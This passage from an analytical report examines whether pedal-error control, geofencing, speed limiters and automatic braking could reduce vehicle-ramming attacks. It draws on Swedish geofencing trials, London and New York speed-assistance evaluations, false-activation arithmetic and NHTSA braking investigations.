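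A false activation also does much less harm at parking speeds. Hardly anyone has a good reason to floor the accelerator a metre from a wall, and a driver who does would lose only a few seconds. A wrong emergency stop at 50 km/h could injure the people inside or cause a crash behind. Engineers can learn from pedal errors because they are common and drivers can say afterwards what they meant to do. Attacks are so rare that even a good system would produce mostly false activations.

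Pedal-error control is acceptable because it works only at low speeds, but that also makes it nearly useless against attacks. At 48 km/h, a car has 36 times the kinetic energy it has at 8 km/h. Even many pedal errors fall outside the system's limits. In November 2025, Canada presented 14 real collisions caused by such errors to an international working group, and only a few would have triggered a system built to Regulation 175, according to a UN meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The group planned to research wider criteria in 2026. Japan's ministry is preparing a consumer test for pedal errors in moving cars, to begin in 2027 at the earliest.

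If these efforts succeed, future cars may block acceleration towards a pedestrian at ordinary driving speeds. That would provide some protection against attacks without the car having to detect the driver's intent. But a system designed to prevent mistakes has to let drivers override it when they mean to accelerate, so an attacker could override it too.

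## Can geofencing keep trucks out of crowds?

A geofence responds to where a vehicle is, regardless of what the driver intends. That suits a pedestrian street, where nobody needs to drive a truck at 50 km/h. But the vehicle needs a correct map, an accurate position and some means of limiting its own speed. Most of the evidence on whether a city can rely on all of these comes from Sweden, which took up geofencing after the Stockholm attack of 2017.

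### From map to brake

A geofenced zone may be as large as a city district or as small as a tunnel entrance, according to Lundh and Lundahl's *Ansvarsfrågan vid automatiserad körning samt nya regler* (2021), a memorandum for the Swedish government. The vehicle usually calculates its position from satellite signals such as GPS, and an onboard computer applies the zone's rule through the vehicle's electronic controls. Some older vehicles lack these, but companies can fit equipment that regulates a mechanical accelerator pedal.

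The rule might cap the speed, switch a hybrid to electric power, or create a "zero zone", where the vehicle can barely move. Limiting the throttle is the simplest way to enforce a cap. It stops a driver from accelerating inside the zone, but a truck that arrives at high speed also has to brake.

A vehicle can download a permanent zone in advance, but a temporary zone, such as one around a street festival, requires a data connection and someone to send out the new boundary in time. Lundh and Lundahl also distinguish voluntary geofences, which the driver can override, from compulsory ones, which the driver cannot.

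*PCARNN–DCBF* (Yu and Scheidegger, 2025) describes a more advanced system that predicts when a vehicle is about to cross a boundary and intervenes beforehand. A keep-in zone is an area the vehicle must not leave, such as a test track, while a keep-out zone is one it must not enter, such as a pedestrian street.

Their controller uses the signed distance to the boundary, which is the distance to the nearest edge, counted as positive on the permitted side and negative on the forbidden side. A car at +20 has 20 metres left, and a car at −2 has gone two metres too far. The controller predicts where the car will be a moment later if the driver changes nothing, and checks a condition:

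predicted distance ≥ (1 − γ) × present distance

Here γ is the share of the remaining distance that the car may use up during the look-ahead. Values around 0.45 worked best. At 0.45, a car 20 metres from the boundary must still be at least 11 metres from it at the end of the look-ahead.

If the car meets the condition, the controller doesn't change the driver's commands. Otherwise, it calculates the smallest change in steering and braking that would meet the condition, a principle Yu and Scheidegger call minimal intervention. If no change would meet it, the controller brakes as hard as it can. An outside service may send the car a new zone or request a stop, but only the onboard controller may operate the brakes and steering.

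Yu and Scheidegger tested controllers designed to keep a car inside a boundary, using a driving simulator with models of an electric Audi and a petrol Lincoln. In 243 of the 655 scenarios, the car was on course to cross the boundary. They scored the controllers on a scale where 1 means intervening exactly when necessary and always keeping the car inside. The best version scored 0.94 for the Audi and 0.92 for the Lincoln. In cases where the car would have stayed inside anyway, the controller still intervened 6.6% of the time for the Audi and 5.0% for the Lincoln.

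These are good results for a difficult control problem, but the simulations didn't reproduce the conditions a truck would face in a city. They covered only cars and fixed keep-in zones, and Yu and Scheidegger leave positioning errors to future work. In a comparison that allowed only braking, the best scores were about 0.8. That comparison may be more relevant to trucks, because a controller that steers a truck away from a zone without detecting people could steer it into someone outside the zone.

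### Where the braking has to begin

A truck needs a lot of room to stop. At a steady deceleration a, a vehicle travelling at speed v stops in v² ÷ 2a. For a truck at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, braking at 3 m/s²:

22.2² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 82 metres

| Speed at the start of braking | Stopping distance at 3 m/s² | Stopping distance at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 82 m | 41 m |
| 50 km/h | 32 m | 16 m |
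| 30 km/h | 12 m | 6 m |

Positioning errors add to these distances. If the truck may be ten metres ahead of its calculated position, it has to start braking ten metres earlier. Every second of delay at 80 km/h adds 22 metres.

A fast truck must therefore start braking before it reaches a boundary at the edge of a crowd. One solution is a speed limit that falls as the truck approaches. A truck that can brake at 3 m/s² can stop before the boundary from about 56 km/h at 40 metres away, 39 km/h at 20 metres and 28 km/h at 10 metres. But a truck on an ordinary road beside a market may pass within 10 metres of the stalls, and this rule would slow it down even if the driver had no intention of turning in.

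A controller that predicts the truck's path can let a driver pass a protected area at normal speed, but it cannot react to a sudden turn until the turn begins. The Berlin truck turned off a road at about 49 km/h. If it had started braking as it crossed the edge of the market, it would have travelled another 15 to 31 metres instead of 60 to 80. Even with perfect positioning, such a geofence would probably have shortened the attack rather than prevented it.

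A permanent low limit on the surrounding streets would help more, at a cost to everyone who uses them.

### Sweden after the Stockholm attack

After the attack on Drottninggatan, a shopping street in central Stockholm, the infrastructure minister, Anna Johansson, met hauliers, vehicle manufacturers, unions, municipalities and public agencies to find ways to make heavy vehicles harder to hijack for attacks. Geofencing was one of the proposals. On 18 May 2017, Scania, the Volvo Group, Volvo Cars, the cities of Stockholm and Gothenburg, and the Swedish Transport Administration agreed to work together and hold demonstrations in 2018, according to Lundh and Lundahl.

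By September the purpose was already much broader. The government (Regeringen) gave the Transport Administration an assignment, *Uppdrag att genomföra test- och demonstrationsprojekt med geostaket i urbana miljöer* (2017). It first cited the need for efficient deliveries in growing cities, then a national target of cutting transport emissions by 70% by 2030, traffic noise, the estimated 5,500 Swedes who die early each year because of air pollution, and the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. One sentence near the end of a long paragraph mentions terrorism. The Transport Administration was not asked to find out whether a geofence could stop an attacker, and although it was to consult the police and the security service, it had to design the tests around the goals of transport policy.

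The demonstration took place in Stockholm in May 2018, with trucks, buses and cars. Euronews (2018) presented it as a defence against vehicle terrorism and reported that a bus in the test could not exceed 20 km/h. Lundh and Lundahl write that the event was meant to show how vehicles and pedestrians could safely share crowded streets.

In December 2018, the partners published an action plan for using geofencing on a larger scale. Its main purpose was to develop technology to help drivers comply with rules on speed, air quality, noise and access, according to the Swedish Transport Administration's *Geofencing*. The agency still saw some potential for geofencing to impede attacks, but said this would also require several other measures.

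A research programme followed from 2019 to 2022, which funded feasibility studies and pilot projects and produced a guide for municipalities. CLOSER, the Gothenburg transport research centre that coordinated the programme, says that geofencing is already used to control vehicles' speed and power source, and that it can also restrict access to an area "in the long run". Restricting access would have been the most useful function on Drottninggatan.

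The programme produced little evidence about the effects of geofencing. The Transport Administration hired the consultants WSP to estimate the potential benefits, but WSP found too little data and had to change the purpose of its study. Solér and Persson (2022) explain in *Geofencing* that most pilot projects had been designed to test technology. Some had measured the wrong thing or included too few vehicles.

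### The Enköping trial

The largest Swedish trial so far took place in 2024 in Enköping, a town west of Stockholm. About 100 vehicles took part, including city buses, delivery trucks, refuse trucks and cars used by home-care workers. Within the zone, the system prevented drivers from using the accelerator to exceed the speed limit, though they could disable it in an emergency.

Drivers broadly accepted the aim of the trial, according to *Successful results in trials with geofencing in Enköping* by VTI, the road research institute that ran the evaluation. They found the system easy to use and said it let them pay more attention to other traffic. But the system showed the wrong speed limit several times and was sometimes slow to switch between zones. The researchers found no effect on general traffic speeds, probably because only about 3% of vehicles were equipped. Earlier studies suggest that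 the share may have to reach 50% to have an effect.

The result is disappointing for road safety, but it has little bearing on attacks. A speed cap works on a truck regardless of what other traffic is doing, so its value against an attack depends on whether the attacker's vehicle has one. The faults in the system are more relevant. A bus driver who gets the wrong limit loses a little time or drives slightly too fast. In a compulsory system that stopped trucks, the same faults could block a street or let a truck into a crowd.

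Some of the companies wanted to keep using geofencing. The bus operator Keolis had activated it in 53 buses and planned to continue after the project ended, according to CLOSER's *Transport companies positive to geofencing for increased traffic safety* (2025). An official in Enköping hoped the municipality would require the technology whenever it bought vehicles.

### Why the aim changed

The change is less surprising given how geofencing was used before the attack. Volvo buses in Gothenburg had used it since 2015 to slow down in crowded places and, if they were hybrids, to switch to electric power. Stockholm bans heavy trucks from much of the city at night, but since 2016 it had exempted some quiet trucks in a trial that used geofencing to control their speed and power source. The attack gave geofencing a new and urgent purpose, but within a few months the older purposes were dominant again.

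Geofencing was bound to be easier to sell as a way to save fuel than as a defence against terrorism. A haulier can expect fewer accidents and lower fuel bills every year, but his trucks will almost certainly never be used in an attack. Solér and Persson report that manufacturers told researchers the main obstacle was a lack of demand, not the technology.

Noise reduction is also easier to achieve gradually than protection against attacks. Residents get some relief if a tenth of a city's trucks switch to electric power at night. But if only a tenth are prevented from entering a pedestrian street at speed, the street still needs protection from the rest.

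Lundh and Lundahl's main proposal for geofencing was to let municipalities exempt vehicles with automatic geofencing from local traffic bans, so that quiet electric deliveries, for example, could take place at night. The government had begun four years earlier by looking for a way to keep trucks away from people, but its investigators were now proposing geofencing as a way to give trucks more access.

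The law had the same effect. If nobody can make geofencing compulsory, a project has to rely on companies that volunteer, and those companies want driver assistance.

### Who could require it?

The government had also asked Transport Analysis, an agency that evaluates transport policy, how to reduce the risk of attacks with heavy vehicles. Its *Measures to reduce risk of vehicular terrorist attacks* (2018) gives priority to keeping attackers from obtaining a vehicle. Automatic locks, burglar alarms and checks on people who rent trucks can all help, and they don't hinder deliveries or anyone else who needs to drive in the area.

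The agency also saw strong potential in controlling vehicles remotely, but it listed several unsolved problems. Positioning had to improve, and it was unclear how to steer a truck safely from a distance without seeing what was happening around it. The technology also had to be hard to bypass. A street would still need physical barriers as long as some vehicles in the area lacked the equipment.

This last point weakens the case for geofencing considerably. A barrier strong enough to stop an unequipped truck will also stop an equipped one, so a geofence adds little where a city has already built one. Geofencing is more useful where barriers are impractical, such as along a wide road or at an entrance that has to stay open for ambulances.

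Transport Analysis also found no clear legal basis for municipalities to restrict a street to vehicles with certain equipment, and recommended clarifying their powers. Three years later, Lundh and Lundahl concluded that companies could use geofencing voluntarily and that public bodies could ask for speed control in their contracts, but that nobody could impose it on all vehicles. They expected widespread use to be possible only in the long term.

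The regulator, Transportstyrelsen (2021), had doubts about even this modest proposal. It supported the ambition but wanted voluntary use and trials first, with compulsory control only in the longer term, if at all. One of its objections was that each municipality could decide for itself what counted as a geofence, so a haulier's trucks might meet one town's requirements but not the next town's.

The regulator's other main objection concerned the map, because Swedish authorities had no legal means of issuing local traffic rules in computer-readable form, and many rules were worded too loosely for a machine to interpret. The national road database contains some of the rules, but staff often have to enter the details by hand, and its designers meant it mainly to inform drivers rather than control vehicles, as Lundh and Lundahl point out. It also leaves out rules that last less than six months,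 according to Solér and Persson. That would exclude street closures for Christmas markets, parades and national holidays, when the crowds are largest.

### Geofences that companies set themselves

Without a public system, a vehicle's operator usually decides where the zones are. The fleet manager sets the rule in Volvo's Safety Zones service for trucks. Scania's equivalent for trucks and buses, Scania Zone, can remind the driver of a rule or apply it automatically, but the driver can override it when necessary. Volvo's Zone Management System for buses controls speed and power source, and on the Gothenburg routes the driver cannot accelerate beyond the limit.

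These systems work well for their purpose. In the Swedish towns of Falun and Borlänge, Keolis used geofencing to limit 14 buses to 30, 15 or 7 km/h, depending on the zone, near schools, in depots and on streets where pedestrians have priority. The company knew its routes and agreed with the drivers' union to try the system.

Zones set by a company are much less suitable for stopping an attack. Fleet managers draw them around places where their own drivers might cause an accident, but an attacker may take the truck somewhere the company never sends it. The truck in the Berlin attack belonged to a Polish haulier, who had no particular reason to draw a zone around a German Christmas market.

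One advantage of the manager's rules is that they still apply if someone steals the truck. Lundh and Lundahl note that Transport Analysis also considered combining a geofence with an alarm for when a truck leaves its planned route. That could alert a haulier to a theft, but the haulier would then have to reach the police in time. A thief could also override a speed cap if the truck's system lets the driver do so.

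Permission to enter a zone is also a weak safeguard if it is tied to the vehicle, because a thief can use it. The Stockholm attacker stole a truck while its driver was making a delivery in the city centre. Pedestrian streets need deliveries, so a system that admitted only authorised vehicles might well have admitted that one. A speed cap would have been more useful. At 7 km/h, the limit the Swedish government had in mind for pedestrian areas, a truck has about a fiftieth of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h, and most people can get out of its way.

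### Which attacks could it have affected?

Truck geofencing could have affected at most three of the 18 terrorist attacks counted earlier (Nice, Berlin and Stockholm), but those three caused most of the deaths.

Even the three truck attacks differ in how well they suit a geofence:

- **Stockholm** is the best case. Drottninggatan is a permanent pedestrian street, so a truck could have stored the zone and its speed limit long in advance.
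- **Nice** would have required a temporary zone. The promenade was closed to traffic for the Bastille Day celebrations, but on most days it runs beside a busy road. A cap that took effect as the truck entered could have saved many lives, because the driver went on for more than a kilometre.
- **Berlin** would have required a zone for the weeks of the Christmas market, and a foreign truck would have had to receive it. The zone would also have had to deal with a sudden turn from an open road.

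A permanent zone of the kind Swedish operators already use therefore fits only one of the 18 attacks. The two deadliest truck attacks would have required temporary zones, which depend on data connections and machine-readable rules that Sweden still lacked in 2021. In all three cases, geofencing would also work only if the truck had the equipment and the driver could not override it.

The attackers had rented or stolen all three trucks, which favours geofencing because rental companies and hauliers can equip whole fleets. A government could begin with them instead of waiting for every private owner to buy a new vehicle. The same companies could also carry out the rental checks and fit the locks that Transport Analysis preferred, neither of which depends on a correctly drawn zone.

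Extending geofencing to cars and vans could in principle cover the other 15 attacks. It would also require equipping many millions of private vehicles whose owners have no fleet manager and little reason to volunteer. These vehicles are most likely to get geofencing through equipment that governments require for other reasons. Solér and Persson expect the European Union's requirement for intelligent speed assistance in new vehicles to increase the number with technology that some geofences could use.

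## Would speed limiters make attacks less deadly?

By law, every new car sold in the European Union since July 2024 has intelligent speed assistance, so the technology is spreading to the cars and vans that truck geofencing would leave out. At best, it would hold an attacker to a lower speed, so that more people could get out of the way or survive being hit, but it can't keep the vehicle away from them.

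### How a car finds the speed limit

The technical rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) allow a vehicle to read road signs with a camera, look up its position on a digital map, or do both. A camera can pick up temporary signs, such as those at roadworks, as long as nothing hides them. A map covers places where the sign is missing or damaged, but it goes out of date, so manufacturers must offer free updates at least once a year for seven years.

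The system must determine the speed limit within two seconds after the vehicle passes a sign, by day or night. The rules are stricter about lighting than the AEB standard, whose performance limits apply only in good light. On a test drive through ordinary traffic, the system must have the right limit for at least 90% of the distance overall and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road.

These rules cover speed limits but not road closures. A promenade closed to traffic for a festival would probably keep its usual limit in the car's computer, unless someone put up a temporary speed sign that the camera could read.

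### What the car does about speeding

Manufacturers can choose among four responses:

| Response | What happens when the driver exceeds the limit |
|---|---|
| Sound | A light flashes, and a sound follows after three to six seconds. It lasts five seconds at most. |
| Vibration | A light flashes, and the accelerator pedal then vibrates for 12 seconds at most. |
| Pedal resistance | The pedal pushes back against the driver's foot within 1.5 seconds, for 20 seconds at most. |
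| Speed control | The car starts to reduce its speed within 1.5 seconds and tries to hold it at or just below the limit. |

The first three are only warnings, and the rules keep them short to avoid annoying people. Speed control intervenes, but the driver can override it with a deliberate action such as pressing the accelerator harder. Drivers can also switch ISA off, although it comes back on each time they start the car. The European Road Safety Charter's official summary, *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*, presents the driver's constant control as a feature of the system.

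Even if the driver did not interfere, speed control would act rather slowly for this purpose. It may not slow a vehicle by more than 3 m/s², and trucks and buses may not use their normal brakes for it at all. Suppose a car passes a 30 km/h sign at 50 km/h, takes the full two seconds to determine the limit and another 1.5 seconds to respond, then slows as hard as the rules allow:

13.9 × 3.5 + (13.9² − 8.3²) ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 69 metres

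The Berlin truck's path through the market was 60 to 80 metres long. A manufacturer could build a faster system, but the rules do not require one.

### Stricter limiters

The oldest kind of limiter that drivers cannot override is the speed governor, which sets a fixed top speed. Truck fleets have used governors for decades, but governors don't adjust to the local speed limit. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) points out that a truck governed to 65 mph (105 km/h) can still do 65 on a 25 mph street. A governor is therefore nearly useless against an attack in a city.

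Active ISA, as Yahoodik and colleagues define it, follows the local speed limit and allows an override only in limited cases. Drivers in New York's municipal fleet cannot switch it off, but they can press a button to suspend it for 15 seconds in case of an emergency, a malfunction or a merge onto a fast highway. Washington, D.C., has passed a law requiring active ISA for drivers convicted of speeding or reckless driving. Such a law selects people by their driving record, which may be a poor predictor of who will attack a crowd.

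### Speed, energy and the risk of death

The argument for limiting an attacker's speed starts with kinetic energy, which is ½mv², where m is the vehicle's mass and v its speed. Halving the speed from 60 to 30 km/h cuts the energy to a quarter:

(30 ÷ 60)² = ¼

Halving a vehicle's speed also doubles the time people have to react. A vehicle 20 metres away arrives in 1.2 seconds at 60 km/h and in 2.4 seconds at 30 km/h.

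The risk of death falls much faster than the energy. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The table combines their results with a figure for 32 km/h (20 mph) from IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024):

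| Impact speed | Kinetic energy, compared with 60 km/h | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 32 km/h | 28% | 1% |
| 50 km/h | 69% | 10% |
| 59 km/h | 97% | 25% |
| 68 km/h | 128% | 50% |

The curve is a logistic regression in which each extra 10 km/h multiplies the odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) by about 3.4. Slowing a car from 60 to 30 km/h would cut a pedestrian's risk of death from about one in four to about one in a hundred.

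Other estimates differ considerably, especially at low speeds. *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour*, a study of collisions in Toronto, cites two sources for the risk of death at 30 km/h, one giving 10% and the other 5%. Such figures are uncertain partly because crash databases contain too many severe cases, as people rarely report minor injuries to the police. Monfort and Mueller weighted their data to correct for this. They also note that the risk reaches 10% at about 56 km/h in German data, compared with 50 km/h in American data, probably because Americans drive taller vehicles.

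Vehicle height makes the most difference to serious injuries. According to IIHS, increasing the impact speed from 24 to 56 km/h raises the risk of serious injury from 9% to 52% with a typical car, and from 11% to 91% with a typical pickup. A lower speed would therefore reduce that risk more in an attack with a pickup, like the one in New Orleans.

### From one pedestrian to a crowd

All of these figures come from ordinary crashes, and Monfort and Mueller's sample included no heavy trucks and nobody under 16. Most drivers who hit a pedestrian don't intend to keep going, but an attacker may run over people who have already fallen or crush them against a wall or a stall. We can't use the curve to estimate how many would survive that at 30 km/h. Survivors may also have severe injuries. Even at 32 km/h, 18% of the pedestrians in the IIHS analysis would suffer a serious injury.

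The number of deaths also depends on how many people the vehicle hits, and an attacker in a dense crowd can hit many without driving fast. In Magdeburg, about 300 people were injured and six died, roughly 2% of the casualties. The driver covered 400 metres in just over a minute, an average of about 24 km/h. In Nice, the truck took just over four minutes to travel more than a kilometre. Even if it had gone two kilometres, its average speed would have been below 30 km/h.

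Average speeds don't show the faster stretches of an attack, where a limiter might have saved lives. But the top speeds in Berlin and Magdeburg were just under 50 km/h, the usual limit in German towns. Speed control set to that limit would not have intervened in either attack, even if the driver could not override it. It would have needed a limit of 30 km/h or less to make much difference.

Kinetic energy also depends on mass, so a 19-tonne truck at 30 km/h has as much as a two-tonne car at 92 km/h. The extra mass matters little when a vehicle hits one person, because even a small car is far heavier than a person, as IIHS notes. It probably matters more in a crowd, since a heavy truck loses less speed with each person or market stall it hits.

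Swedish plans for geofencing involved much lower caps, closer to walking pace. Scania (2017) suggested limits of 10 to 15 km/h in pedestrian areas. EU rules don't require speed control to work below 20 km/h, so a manufacturer may leave it to the driver to observe lower limits. Whatever the cap, the driver still controls the steering.

### Trials in London and New York

Fleet trials provide good evidence that limiters reduce speeding. Transport for London's *Intelligent Speed Assistance on London Buses* (2016) describes the Transport Research Laboratory's evaluation, on two bus routes, of a system that stopped drivers from accelerating beyond the limit. Yahoodik and colleagues report that in 20 mph (32 km/h) zones, the share of time above the limit fell from 14.9% to 1.0% on one route and from 17.8% to 3.3% on the other. Across all zones, the buses stayed within the limit 97 to 99% of the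 time, according to Transport for London's *Successful trials prove effectiveness of speed limiting technology on buses* (2016).

Drivers disliked the system at first because of faults in its calibration and installation. They complained much less once engineers fixed these faults, according to a case study by the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads. London has required active intelligent speed assistance (ISA) on new buses since 2019, and by August 2024 about 4,500 buses, half the fleet, had it. The city's transport authority also fitted limiters to about 360 of its own vehicles. Speeding incidents fell by 62%, with no increase in harsh braking, according to Road Safety Awards' *Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) on the TfL fleet*.

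New York's trial had a stronger design because it included a control group. Yahoodik and colleagues compared 270 municipal vehicles and school buses with 270 similar vehicles that had no limiter, over 60 days before and 60 days after activation. They excluded time when a vehicle was travelling more than 5 mph below the limit, since a driver stuck in traffic cannot speed. The share of the remaining time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell from 3.17% to 1.14% in the equipped vehicles, a drop of 64%. In the control group it rose slightly, from 3.13% to 3.43%.

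The city also fitted speed limiters to 130 vehicles with a record of habitual speeding. In the first month, their severe speeding fell by 49%, but they spent slightly more time at up to 11 mph over the limit, where the limiters did not act. This would be expected if some drivers drove as fast as the limiters allowed.

The 11 mph margin was meant to help drivers get used to the technology, but a setting that works for a fleet can be of little use against attacks. On a 20 mph street, the limiter allows 31 mph (50 km/h), which is as fast as the attackers in Berlin and Magdeburg drove. The system also sometimes matched vehicles to the wrong road where roads were stacked or parallel, and staff had to correct the map by hand in some places so that vehicles did not slow down for a neighbouring road's limit.

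Both cities tested the limiters on employees doing their jobs. The results show that the equipment can limit a vehicle's speed when the driver cooperates, or at least doesn't resist. They provide almost no evidence about drivers determined to go faster.

### Accuracy and use in private cars

The EU's test measures accuracy over distance, which can make a system look better than it is because a car may travel a long way between changes of speed limit. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research centre, therefore checked whether cars had the right limit at the points where it changed. It drove three models for more than 4,500 miles (7,200 km), according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. The worst had the right limit for 91% of the distance, enough to meet the EU's overall threshold, but at only 74% of the changes. The best had it for 98% of the distance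 and at 90% of the changes, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink*.

The second measure is more relevant to attacks, because a driver who turns off a main road into a pedestrian street crosses the kind of boundary where these systems make most of their mistakes.

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, is making its road tests more demanding. Until 2025, it used a 100 km route (Euro NCAP, *On-road driving*). Its new programme covers about 1,900 km (1,200 miles) in at least three countries, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The EU's vehicle safety standards are due for review in 2027 (ETSC, 2026).

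Thatcham's findings suggest that errors may also reduce drivers' confidence in ISA and lead some to switch it off, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Manufacturers must report to the authorities how much of the time ISA is on and how often drivers override the limit. The authorities had to send these figures to the Commission every six months for two years from July 2024. These figures would be much better evidence than surveys, in which people often have to guess how they would react to a system they have never used.

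Surveys suggest that many drivers would switch off the more irritating speed assistance systems. ETSC's *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)* cites a survey by the carmakers' association ACEA, which found that drivers would be 90% likely to turn off a system that used sound. ETSC was arguing against sound warnings at the time, so it had a reason to pick that figure. IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026) reports that more than 60% of drivers surveyed in the United States said they would accept audible and visual warnings, and about half would accept a car that actively slowed down.

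Drivers' use of lane-keeping assistance, which also corrects people who may not want it, is a rough guide to how they might treat intelligent speed assistance (ISA). In a survey of more than 13,500 European motoring-club members reported by the FIA, the international motoring federation, nearly a third did not use lane-keeping assistance and another third turned it off. If drivers treated ISA the same way, only about a third would use it. ISA would then do less for road safety, and an attacker could switch it off in any case.

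### The missing official claim

No official body appears to have claimed that ISA would help against terrorism. The European Commission justified its rules as a way to prevent accidents. Transport for London wanted to halve the number of people killed or seriously injured on the city's roads, and New York wanted to improve safety for its staff and the public. Sweden considered speed caps after the Stockholm attack, but only as part of geofencing.

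The closest thing to a claim that speed limiters would make attacks less deadly comes from the truck manufacturer Scania. In a 2017 article on geofencing, Scania suggested that remote technology could shut down a truck if someone hijacked it to harm people. It mentioned speed limiters separately, citing tests on 47 London buses, as a way to reduce accidents and improve traffic flow.

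## How often would such a system stop the wrong driver?

Speed limiters, geofences and automatic brakes would be more useful against an attacker if the driver could not override them, but they would also be more of a nuisance, and sometimes a danger, to everyone else. Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate system would mostly stop people who meant no harm.

### The arithmetic of rare events

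Suppose, as an illustration, that 300 million vehicles each meet one ambiguous situation near pedestrians a year. A driver might head towards people who step aside at the last moment, for example, or mount a kerb to let a fire engine pass. Suppose also that a detector wrongly stops the vehicle in one such situation in a million:

300,000,000 × 1 ÷ 1,000,000 = 300 wrongful stops a year

The 18 terrorist attacks in the West between January 2014 and March 2025 average about 1.6 a year. Even if the detector caught every one, 300 of about 302 activations each year would be wrong, or more than 99%.

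More generally, let F be the number of wrongful stops a year, A the number of attacks and d the share of attacks that the detector catches:

share of activations that are wrong = F ÷ (F + d × A)

A detector a hundred times better, with one error in 100 million, would make only three wrongful stops a year. But even if it detected every attack (d = 1), about 65% of its activations (3 ÷ 4.6) would be wrong. For half of them to be right, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 190 million.

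The count of attacks also matters. The 18 attacks come from the whole of the West, but 300 million is roughly the number of vehicles in the United States alone, so the comparison flatters the detector. On the other hand, it leaves out attackers without an ideology. Jenkins and Butterworth's database, which includes them, lists 85 American attacks since 2012, or about six a year. The table assumes that the detector catches every attack:

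| Ambiguous situations per vehicle a year | Error rate | Wrongful stops a year | Share wrong with 1.6 attacks a year | Share wrong with 6 attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 300 | 99.5% | 98% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 3 | 65% | 33% |
| 50 | 1 in 1 million | 15,000 | 99.99% | 99.96% |
| 50 | 1 in 100 million | 150 | 99% | 96% |

Anyone who drives in a city probably faces far more than one ambiguous situation a year. If they face closer to one a week, even the better detector is wrong at least 96% of the time.

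TRENDS's much broader worldwide count of nearly 800 incidents since January 2021 suggests roughly 150 a year. The world has roughly 1.5 billion vehicles. If each met one ambiguous situation a year and the detector misjudged one in a million of them, it would wrongly stop 1,500 vehicles a year, and about nine in ten activations would be wrong. With one error in 100 million, about one in eleven would be wrong. The detector could therefore be right most of the time only if it were extraordinarily accurate and could also recognise a man driving at his former partner, which looks quite different from an attack on a crowd.

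It would be hard to show that a detector was that accurate. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 100 million, engineers would need to observe about 300 million ambiguous situations without an error. Under the first set of assumptions, it would take every vehicle in the country a year to produce that many.

A system could be worth having even if a high share of its stops were wrongful, because its value also depends on how much harm each wrongful stop does. The 18 attacks killed 152 people, or about 13.5 a year. If a system prevented all of those deaths but made 300 wrongful stops a year, about one wrongful stop in 22 would have to kill someone before the system caused more deaths than it prevented. No design described so far would come close to preventing all of those deaths.

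False activations are a much smaller share of the total for ordinary AEB because the danger it addresses is common. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, requires AEB in new light vehicles. Its rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), reports that crashes killed 6,272 pedestrians in the United States in 2019 and injured about 76,000. It cites an IIHS estimate that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by about a quarter. If that meant 20,000 fewer casualties, 300 false activations would equal about 1.5% of that number. Nearly all activations for accidents would then be correct, but at the same error rate nearly all activations for attacks would be false, because attacks are so rare.

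### How often cars brake for no reason

No manufacturer has deployed an attack detector in ordinary traffic, so the closest evidence is false braking by AEB and cruise control. American drivers can report a suspected defect to NHTSA, which may open an investigation and seek a recall.

The largest of these cases by number of vehicles concerns the Honda CR-V and Accord. By April 2024, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints of inadvertent braking, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Across all its sources, including Honda's records, the regulator counted 47 crashes. The investigation covered nearly 3 million vehicles, according to AP News' *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* (2024).

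NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes a separate investigation into the Honda Insight and Passport. Honda suggested in both cases that some customers might not have understood the system and its limitations. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the fault or had told them the system normally worked this way.

NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) covers 156,376 Volkswagen Atlas vehicles. The regulator reviewed 264 separate reports, eight of which alleged injuries, according to *Volkswagen Preliminary Evaluation PE23017*. In December 2024, NHTSA began a closer analysis of the 101,066 vehicles from the 2019 model year.

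In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles, mostly Tucsons, because they could brake earlier than drivers expected, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026). The company attributed the early braking to conservatively tuned camera software, and the remedy was new software that brakes at a time and distance closer to what drivers expect.

| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Alleged crashes |
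|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Nearly 3 million | 1,294 | 0.4 | 31 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | 156,376 | 264 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 37 | 0 |

The Honda CR-V and Accord figures include only complaints made to the regulator, while the others also include the manufacturers' reports. Tesla's number is by far the highest, but it concerns a different function. Drivers were using cruise control or the company's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems, and NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) distinguishes the problem from AEB. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds at highway speeds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Complaints became rare after software updates in 2022, with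 only three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 because it saw little danger to drivers, but it did not rule out a defect.

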